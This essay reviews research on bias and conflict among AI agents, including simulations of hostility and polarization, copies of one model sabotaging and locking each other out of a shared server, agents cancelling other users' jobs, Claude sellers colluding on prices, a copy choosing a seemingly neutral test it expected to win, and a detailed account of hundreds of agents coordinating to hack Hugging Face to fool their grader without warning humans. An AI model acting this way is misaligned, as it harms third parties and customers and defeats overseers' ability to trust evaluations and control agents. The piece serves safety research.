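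In *The Coevolution of Parochial Altruism and War* (2007), Jung-Kyoo Choi and Samuel Bowles simulated war between groups of agents. Agents could inherit altruism, which made them give up something for their group, and hostility to outsiders, which lost them the benefits of trade. Agents with both traits fought for their group, groups with more fighters tended to win, and the winners' offspring replaced the losers. The two traits could spread only together, because the combination helped groups win wars. The populations usually had either many altruistic fighters and frequent war, or tolerant, selfish agents and mostly peaceful trade.

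Some of these assumptions fit AI agents well. Developers keep the versions that score best and copy them exactly, so a model's name may predict its behavior better than color predicted an agent's behavior on the grid. A company that runs hundreds of copies together also creates the kind of neighborhood where agents benefit from helping others with the same label. When a customer replaces one vendor's agents with another's, the losing group disappears, as it does in Choi and Bowles's model.

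Other assumptions do not carry over to AI agents. People decide which version of an agent to copy, so an agent does not produce offspring just by doing well at a task. People can also reject a version because it is biased. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) points out that "an agent can be forked or repurposed at will". A human fighter who dies can have no more children, but a company can restart a deleted copy, so self-sacrifice does much less harm to a line of agents.

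Retraining differs from both models because it can change every copy at once, using scores that people choose. An agent rewarded for its team's total benefits from hurting rivals only if that raises the total. An agent rewarded for its winning margin (its own score minus the rival's) has a *b* of 1 by design. If it carried that goal into a negotiation with a similar agent, the only deal both could accept would be an even split. Developers can check for this risk in advance by looking at how they score competitive training games.

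### Hostility under threat

Abdurahman, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025) simulated hostility directly in *Realistic threat perception drives intergroup conflict*. They placed 25 language-model agents in a virtual town for three days and divided them into two arbitrary groups. Each agent had its own personality and planned its own days. Throughout the simulation, the researchers inserted statements into the agents' context asserting or denying that the other group posed a realistic threat (to safety and resources) or a symbolic threat (to values and traditions).

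Realistic and symbolic threats both increased hostile acts, but realistic threats had about twice the effect (statistical model coefficients of 0.33 and 0.16). Adding a symbolic threat made almost no difference when agents already faced a realistic one. Hostile acts peaked early and then declined. Agents that had peaceful contact with the other group in one hour committed fewer hostile acts in the next.

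In-group bias seems to have been part of how threats led to hostile acts. Symbolic threat affected hostile acts almost entirely by increasing in-group bias, while realistic threat also had a direct effect. Bias in one hour predicted bias in the next, but hateful language predicted neither more hateful language nor more hostile acts. The researchers controlled only the threats, not the bias, so the evidence that bias caused hostility is weaker than the evidence that threats did.

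They also found a pattern of activity inside the model that distinguished hostile responses from peaceful ones. Strengthening it raised the average hostility of the model's responses from 1.6 to 4.4 on a five-point scale. Strengthening the patterns associated with threat had a much smaller effect.

The main weakness is that the prompt told the agents they were threatened, whatever the other group did. One line read, "You strongly feel physically threatened by Group B". A model given this line may write hostile acts because threatened characters do so in stories. The researchers also chose Mistral's models because ChatGPT and Claude suppress hostility, so the rates are weak evidence about the agents that most companies use. Other experiments do not show a consistent effect. Persecution by another group had mixed effects on Chen's agents, and rationing cooperation reduced bias in Lee's.

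When the prompt denied both threats, the agents stayed mostly neutral or cooperative, even though they still belonged to different groups. Group labels alone may therefore rarely lead to conflict. But the denials themselves might have calmed the agents, so a town with group labels and no statements about threat would have been a better baseline.

### Camps that form without labels

Agents can also divide themselves into groups. Piao, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of human-like polarization among large language model agents*, had thousands of agents, most of them running on ChatGPT, discuss American politics. About 40% of the agents started out neutral on each issue. By the end, 22.5% were neutral between the parties, 5.1% were neutral on banning abortion, and 0.4% on gun control. The rest had moved into left-leaning and right-leaning camps.

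The agents could choose whom to talk to, and they increasingly chose members of their own camp. By the end, between 48.5% and 88.3% of conversations were between members of the same camp, depending on the issue. Agents also described their own camp more favorably, although no prompt asked them to favor it. Hearing from the other side did not reliably moderate an agent's views and sometimes made them more extreme.

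The setup encouraged some of this. Each agent had to give reasons for its current opinion and then write messages to persuade others, so it spent most of its time arguing for one side. Partisan argument about guns and abortion is also common in the text that models learn from. The agents only disagreed, with nothing to divide and no way to harm each other, so the study shows how camps could form but not that they would fight.

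*An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics* (Hashemi and Macy, 2026) analyzed 7 million posts and interactions by 32,000 agents on Chirper.ai, a social network for language models. Posts about humans contained more anger and less joy than other posts, but also more optimism. Hashemi and Macy scored each agent's average attitude toward humans from −1 to 1 and found that the scores clustered at the two ends. Part of that split may be an artifact of the scoring, because an agent with only one post about humans can score only −1, 0 or 1, so agents that rarely mention humans will often score at an extreme.

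### When agents have different instructions

Conflict can also break out between agents with no group labels. Anthropic gave three copies of one Claude model control of the same server and told each to rewrite the same program in a different programming language. None knew at first that the others existed. With every model tested, the copies quickly assumed that someone was deliberately obstructing them and began to sabotage one another while protecting their own work.

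Copies of Claude Mythos 5 agreed on a truce in 98% of 120 runs, while most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 either ended when one copy locked the others out or never settled. The Mythos models often locked the others out before agreeing to a truce, so more capable models were not always less aggressive. In several runs, copies of Mythos 5 held a contest to see which language performed best, and the losing copies gave up their own assignments.

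These fights broke out even though the agents ran on the same model. Sharing a model also did not guarantee cooperation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, where Claude agents that could talk to each other all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same time.

The tasks in the server experiment could not all succeed. In *Worse Together* (2026), Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen studied agents whose users wanted different things but could compromise. They compared a team, in which each user had a separate agent, with a single agent that served everyone. The table shows the results for Claude Opus 5 when team members could send each other messages:

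| Shared resource | Measure | One agent for everyone | One agent per user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | Share of best possible result | 64% | 30% |
| Queue for software changes | Share of best possible result | 92% | 81% |
| Clinic calendar | Urgent patient seen on time and displaced patient rebooked | 84% | 71% |

In a fourth setting, agents ordered food or booked restaurants and trips for groups of users. One user in each group made a specific request, and a single agent honored it about twice as often as a team of agents did.

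Little of this looks like hostility. In the computing setting, many agents in large teams never did anything, and none took charge of prioritizing jobs. In the group orders, the request nearly always reached the agent placing the order, but it was in that agent's context only 47% to 67% of the time when the agent ordered. Preventing agents from ordering until they had read their messages made 73% of failed Opus 5 runs succeed, compared with 46% from simply rerunning them.

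The closest thing to conflict was interference with other users' work. In the computing setting, the GPT and Qwen agents canceled or shrank other users' jobs without consent 3.9 to 7.1 times per run, compared with 0.59 times for Sonnet 5 agents and zero for Opus 5 agents. However, runs with interference usually had better results for the whole group. An agent that cancels a minor job to make room for an important one may be overstepping its authority without meaning to harm the other user.

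Agents with different interests do not always come into conflict. In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), agents traded books on behalf of employees and generally traded well. The market fell short mostly because the agents knew too little about what their users liked to read. This was an easy case, since everyone had brought a book to give away and a swap could please both sides.

### Whether bias adds anything

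The experiments so far suggest that conflict will come mostly from the clashing interests of owners and users. Copies of one model fought over a server when their tasks were incompatible, while agents with group labels but no sense of threat were mostly peaceful. An owner can also tell its agents to beat a competitor, which requires no bias in the model. In the bargaining example, two equally hostile groups can still reach a deal unless each would give up a point to take less than a point from the other. Even in Weisel and Böhm's study of rival football fans, only a minority chose to harm the other side.

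This argument explains why groups disagree better than it explains why some of them fail to reach a settlement. Anthropic's copies reached a truce when they recognized that the others were following incompatible instructions rather than being hostile. A group label could make this harder to recognize by suggesting a motive, as it did for the agent in Lee's simulation that assumed a rivalry.

Interests and labels will also tend to coincide, because agents working for one company share both its goals and its name. A real dispute between two companies' agents would then create a record of each side favoring itself, and most of Chen's agents learned to favor insiders from that kind of history. Bias might add little to a first dispute but make later ones harder to resolve, even when the companies' interests hardly clash.

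A small change to Anthropic's experiment could test this. Researchers would keep the three incompatible tasks but give two of the three copies the same team name. The teammates would still have as much reason to stop each other as to stop the third copy. If the name has no effect, the first lockout by either teammate should target the third copy about half the time. If more than 59% of 120 such lockouts targeted the third copy, the result would be unlikely to be due to chance.

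If the label makes no difference, companies can focus on setting clear rules for dividing shared resources and having a person or lead agent settle disputes. If teammates spare each other and attack the outsider, companies should also consider hiding which company each agent works for, at least while the agents negotiate.

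## Whether agents could together neglect human interests

Fights between agents are easy to notice because somebody's job disappears or somebody gets locked out of a server. People could also lose out while agents get along well. Suppose an agent needs someone to check a document. A second agent will answer in seconds and a person will answer after lunch, so the first agent sends the document to the second and rates the quick reply highly. The next agent that needs a reviewer sees that rating and makes the same choice. Each decision has a sensible reason, but after a year people may get little of the work and have little influence over how agents do it.

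None of this requires bias. Anthropic expects some institutions to become agent-only simply because agents outcompete people on speed or cost. Bias could speed up the process, since many models prefer AI-written text when it is unlabeled. An agent assigned to monitor others might also shield them, as models did in the shutdown experiments.

### A slight preference at every stage

Suppose 1,000 people and 1,000 AI agents offer to do some work, and the two groups are equally good at it. Five agents screen the offers in turn. Each passes 55% of the offers it receives from agents and 45% of those it receives from people.

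| Offers remaining | From people | From agents | People's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1,000 | 1,000 | 50% |
| After stage 1 | 450 | 550 | 45% |
| After stage 2 | 203 | 303 | 40% |
| After stage 3 | 91 | 166 | 35% |
| After stage 4 | 41 | 92 | 31% |
| After stage 5 | 18 | 50 | 27% |

An agent is only 1.2 times as likely as a person to pass any one stage, but it is 2.7 times as likely to pass all five:

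*(0.55 ÷ 0.45)⁵ ≈ 2.7*

Someone who audited a single stage would probably miss the problem. In a sample of 100 offers from agents and 100 from people, the auditor would expect 55 of the agents' offers to pass and 45 of the people's, and a gap that large comes up by chance about one time in six. To have an 80% chance of detecting the preference, the auditor would need about 390 offers of each kind, and the last three stages never receive that many from people. Comparing the start of the process with the end works much better, because the difference between 50 successes in 1,000 for agents and 18 in 1,000 for people is very unlikely to be due to chance.

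The preference multiplies like this only if each screener applies it independently. If all five object to the same thing, such as spelling mistakes, the first will remove most of the people who make them, leaving the others less to object to. Ratings could instead strengthen the effect. If passing one stage improves an offer's rating at the next, so that the gap between the pass rates for agents and people grows by 4 percentage points each time, 71 agents and 11 people get through.

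Splitting a task among agents can hide harm as well as bias. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson of the Cooperative AI Foundation describes a hacking group that had Claude break a spying campaign into harmless-looking pieces and hand them to other Claude agents. Anderson argues that agents can therefore be safe individually but unsafe as a group.

### The Hugging Face incident

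In July 2026, hundreds of agents together disregarded people's interests. OpenAI was running a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym on tens of thousands of agents, each of which was supposed to work alone. Perhaps 30% to 40% of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. On July 8, an agent with an impossible task noticed that other agents were using the same internal software service and left a note there asking for help. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents had posted over a thousand messages. Between July 10 and 13, about 700 agents took part in a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, mostly hoping to learn how OpenAI would grade the test.

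*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives the fullest account of how the agents behaved. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. They spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning. They found that roughly 1,200 agents used the message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 95% of the agents involved in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not plan to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

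The agents soon formed something like an organization. The agent that started the board was running low on its computing budget, so it passed its notes to a newcomer with the same task and a much larger budget. The newcomer sent out about 10% of all the assignments on the board during its active periods, and other agents passed on parts of their assignments. Of 30 agents the investigators picked at random, 9 had received work that could be traced back to the newcomer.

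The agents also developed rules. An agent could post HOLD to ask others to wait or VETO to stop a plan, and only a shared file's owner could change it. In one case, an owner stopped responding and its file vanished. A teammate with a spare copy worried about breaking the single-owner rule, so it looked up how an agent had handled a similar situation, announced a countdown, and replaced the file when nobody objected. The owner later thanked it. But the rules did not always work. Another agent announced a risky plan, allowed about 40 seconds for a veto, and went ahead.

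Some agents risked failing their own tasks by running experiments on their own systems so that others could learn from the results. Some recruited other agents and pressured those who were reluctant. One recruiter told a hesitant volunteer that the experiment "saves hundreds", and another agent replied "Sacrifice rational" when it accepted a similar request.

No agent warned a human, and a search of all the transcripts found only three to six that considered it. One decided that reporting was not its task, and another wrote, "We can notify? No user." Some raised their concerns on the message board instead. One agent that wanted to email a researcher to ask for access to data first asked the board for permission. Another agent vetoed the email because it would manipulate a real person, and the first agent obeyed.

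OpenAI staff had seen signs of trouble without any warning from the agents. According to OpenAI's report on the incident, a monitoring tool raised an alert on June 27. Staff traced it to agents using an earlier message board and decided that the test did not need to stop.

### Whether group identity caused it

The agents called one another "peers" and the group "the collective" or "the swarm", which sounds like group identity. But all the requests on the board came from other agents, so nobody can tell whether the agents would have given less help to a person with the same need.

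Wijk and colleagues examined the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour for new arrivals. An agent could have several motives:

| Motive | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learn about or reach the grading program | 97 |
| Find solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Obtain shared tools or access | 66 |
| Explore whatever turned up | 44 |
| Carry out an assignment from another agent | 25 |
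| Reset the program the agent had to exploit | 25 |
| Help peers, strengthen the collective or return a favor | 21 |

The two most common motives come from the test. Agents with impossible tasks could pass only by fooling the grader, and a method that worked for one might work for all of them, so they had a common interest before they shared a name. The first known note of this kind, from May, also had nothing to do with a group. An agent in a training run could not get a file it needed, so it wrote, "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!"

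A common interest does not fully explain the agents' behavior. An agent that cared only about its own score would have used the others' discoveries and contributed nothing, but the investigators did not notice such free-riding. Agents shared discoveries that were no use for their own tasks, and some ended their own runs early.

The agents making these sacrifices usually gave up little, however. Recruiters looked for agents that had almost used up their budgets, and many volunteers thought they had already disqualified themselves by seeing a forbidden answer. If such an agent has a 1% chance of passing, and its experiment would raise the chances of 300 others by 0.1 percentage points each, volunteering gives up 0.01 expected passes of its own and adds 300 × 0.001 = 0.3 among the others. It will volunteer if it values another agent's success at more than a thirtieth of its own. The agent that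 had first proposed one kind of experiment pulled out minutes before submitting its answer, because it decided the risk to its own task was too high.

Deference explains the sacrifices at least as well as loyalty does. One volunteer wrote, "We should obey collective." Agents treated the board as an authority that could permit or forbid actions, and one took the absence of a HOLD as permission to continue. Anderson reports that OpenAI blames this deference partly on subagent training, in which models learn to carry out work for an agent that directs them. A model with that training might obey a message from another agent much as it would obey a user. This would be less worrying than a general strategy of joining forces to get rewards, because developers could change the training.

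Conformity also played a part. One agent recognized that the attack was outside its assignment but continued, citing the impossible task and "peers doing it". On July 11, the share of agents on the board taking part rose from about 20% to more than 90%. But the rise began just after one agent reported a breakthrough, so the attack looked more useful as well as more popular. Anderson adds that agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat, so those who found it may have been unusually easy to persuade.

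Some of what looks like conformity may not have involved any influence between agents. Nearly all the agents ran on one model and faced similar problems, so many could have reached the same decision separately. Two agents that wanted to organize their messages invented personal mailboxes about five hours apart, and the second apparently had not seen the first one's mailbox. OpenAI had also trained the research model while an earlier message board existed, so the model may have learned that looking for other agents is useful.

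Cooperating was not unusual for agents either. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, was "not so surprised" that the agents had worked together, according to Fortune's *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months* (2026). His company hosts spaces where people can send their agents to collaborate. Anderson also notes that copies of Anthropic's Mythos 5 coordinated through public code repositories during tests by the UK AI Security Institute, so the behavior is not limited to one developer's models.

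The agents' shared task and their deference to other agents therefore explain most of their conduct. Group identity may have made some agents more willing to help, but the evidence for it is mainly the words they used, and a model trained on text about swarms and teams could use those words without any attachment to the group. The agents also showed little sign of hostility toward people. They worked hard to fool the automated grader and evade security checks, but they rarely discussed hiding from humans.

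The transcripts, which Wijk and colleagues estimate cover a bit over 90% of the activity on the board, are good evidence about who did what but weaker evidence about motives. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the incident, did most of the reading, and the investigators found that it made mistakes and often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. The investigators had no time to check its list of motives closely, and they warn that its summaries may make the agents seem better coordinated than they were.

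Even perfect transcripts could not show what the agents would have done under other conditions. Researchers could find out by repeating the situation in a sealed simulation and varying whether the request for help seems to come from another agent, a human tester or an automated script. If agents take greater risks for other agents than for people who need the same thing, group identity probably matters. Researchers could also give some of the agents tasks they can solve honestly. If those agents stay away from the board, the common interest probably held the group together.

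### Collusion among Claude agents

Anthropic's experiments with groups of Claude agents provide a simpler case in which people would lose out. Three to eight agents sold the same product, bought it at the same wholesale price, and had instructions to maximize their own profit. When they could message one another privately, they began to collude almost immediately and had agreed on minimum prices by the third round. One wrote in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin". Without private messages, they still matched one another's prices to the penny by watching the public listings.

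Anthropic does not describe any group labels in this experiment, and self-interest is enough to explain the result. Suppose four sellers pay 10 per unit for a product, and 100 customers each buy one unit per round. If all four charge 15, each sells 25 units and makes 25 × 5 = 125 per round. A seller that cuts its price to 14 gets all the customers and makes 100 × 4 = 400 that round, but makes nothing afterward if the others respond by cutting their prices to cost. Keeping the price at 15 earns 375 over three rounds and 500 over four, so undercutting is more profitable only if three or fewer rounds remain, including the current one. At 15, the customers together pay 500 more per round than they would at cost, even though none of the sellers is hostile to them.

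Replacing one Claude seller with a person or another company's agent would test whether the Claude agents' shared identity contributes to collusion. If the remaining Claude agents colluded just as readily with the replacement, sharing a model would matter only because it makes them think alike.

Agents do think alike. In another experiment, 18 of 30 agents independently gave a branch of their code the same name. In a third, agents competed for limited space in a queue and flooded it with requests, up to 30 times a second. In one run, the system accepted 117 of 2.4 million requests. The agents would have shut out anyone else who needed the queue, even though they were not cooperating.

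Groups of agents can also overlook facts that matter to a person. Anthropic gave groups of four agents decisions such as whom to hire. The facts they all knew favored the wrong option, while the facts favoring the right one were divided among them. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time, and groups of other Claude models only 17% to 36%. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. A job applicant whose best qualification is known to only one of four agents could miss out on the job this way, even if none of the agents prefers AI systems to people.

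Agents can settle a dispute fairly among themselves and still neglect people's interests. Copies of Mythos 5 ended their fight over the server with a contest that their users had not agreed to. In one case, the copy that favored the programming language Rust looked for a test that would seem neutral but that Rust would probably win.

Another study by Anthropic compared single agents with teams that worked as a consultancy or a software company. The teams' solutions were more effective but less ethical. The team members had different roles and a common goal, so the difference could be another effect of dividing up the work, without any loyalty to the team.

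### Reasons for reassurance

Many models treat people fairly when they recognize them, and some, such as Claude Opus 5.5 in Chen's experiments, hardly favor their own side even after watching others do it. Agents can also restrain one another. The veto on emailing a researcher protected a real person, and one agent refused to join the attack because it considered the attack malicious. In the server experiment, many of the copies that agreed to a truce also cleaned up the harmful code they had written and asked for a human to step in.

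The Hugging Face incident also happened under unusual conditions. OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to measure what the models could do, and it reports that the guardrails in its public products would have identified the activity as unsafe. Anderson points out that the agents never moved on from cheating on their test to a more ambitious goal.

But fair treatment of people depends on the agent noticing that a person is involved, so a model's courtesy toward its users offers little protection to people it never encounters. The agents on the message board had no user to talk to, and Hugging Face's staff and customers were not part of the conversation. In the screening example, too, people appear only as text in a set of offers.

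Companies can give each agent a person to report rule-breaking to and an easy way to do it, since some of OpenAI's agents saw no way to raise the alarm. They can then test whether agents use it by placing them in a simulation where other agents are already breaking the rules. If agents report strangers but not copies of themselves, that would be much better evidence of group loyalty than anything in the OpenAI transcripts. If they report neither, removing group bias would not fix the failure to report.
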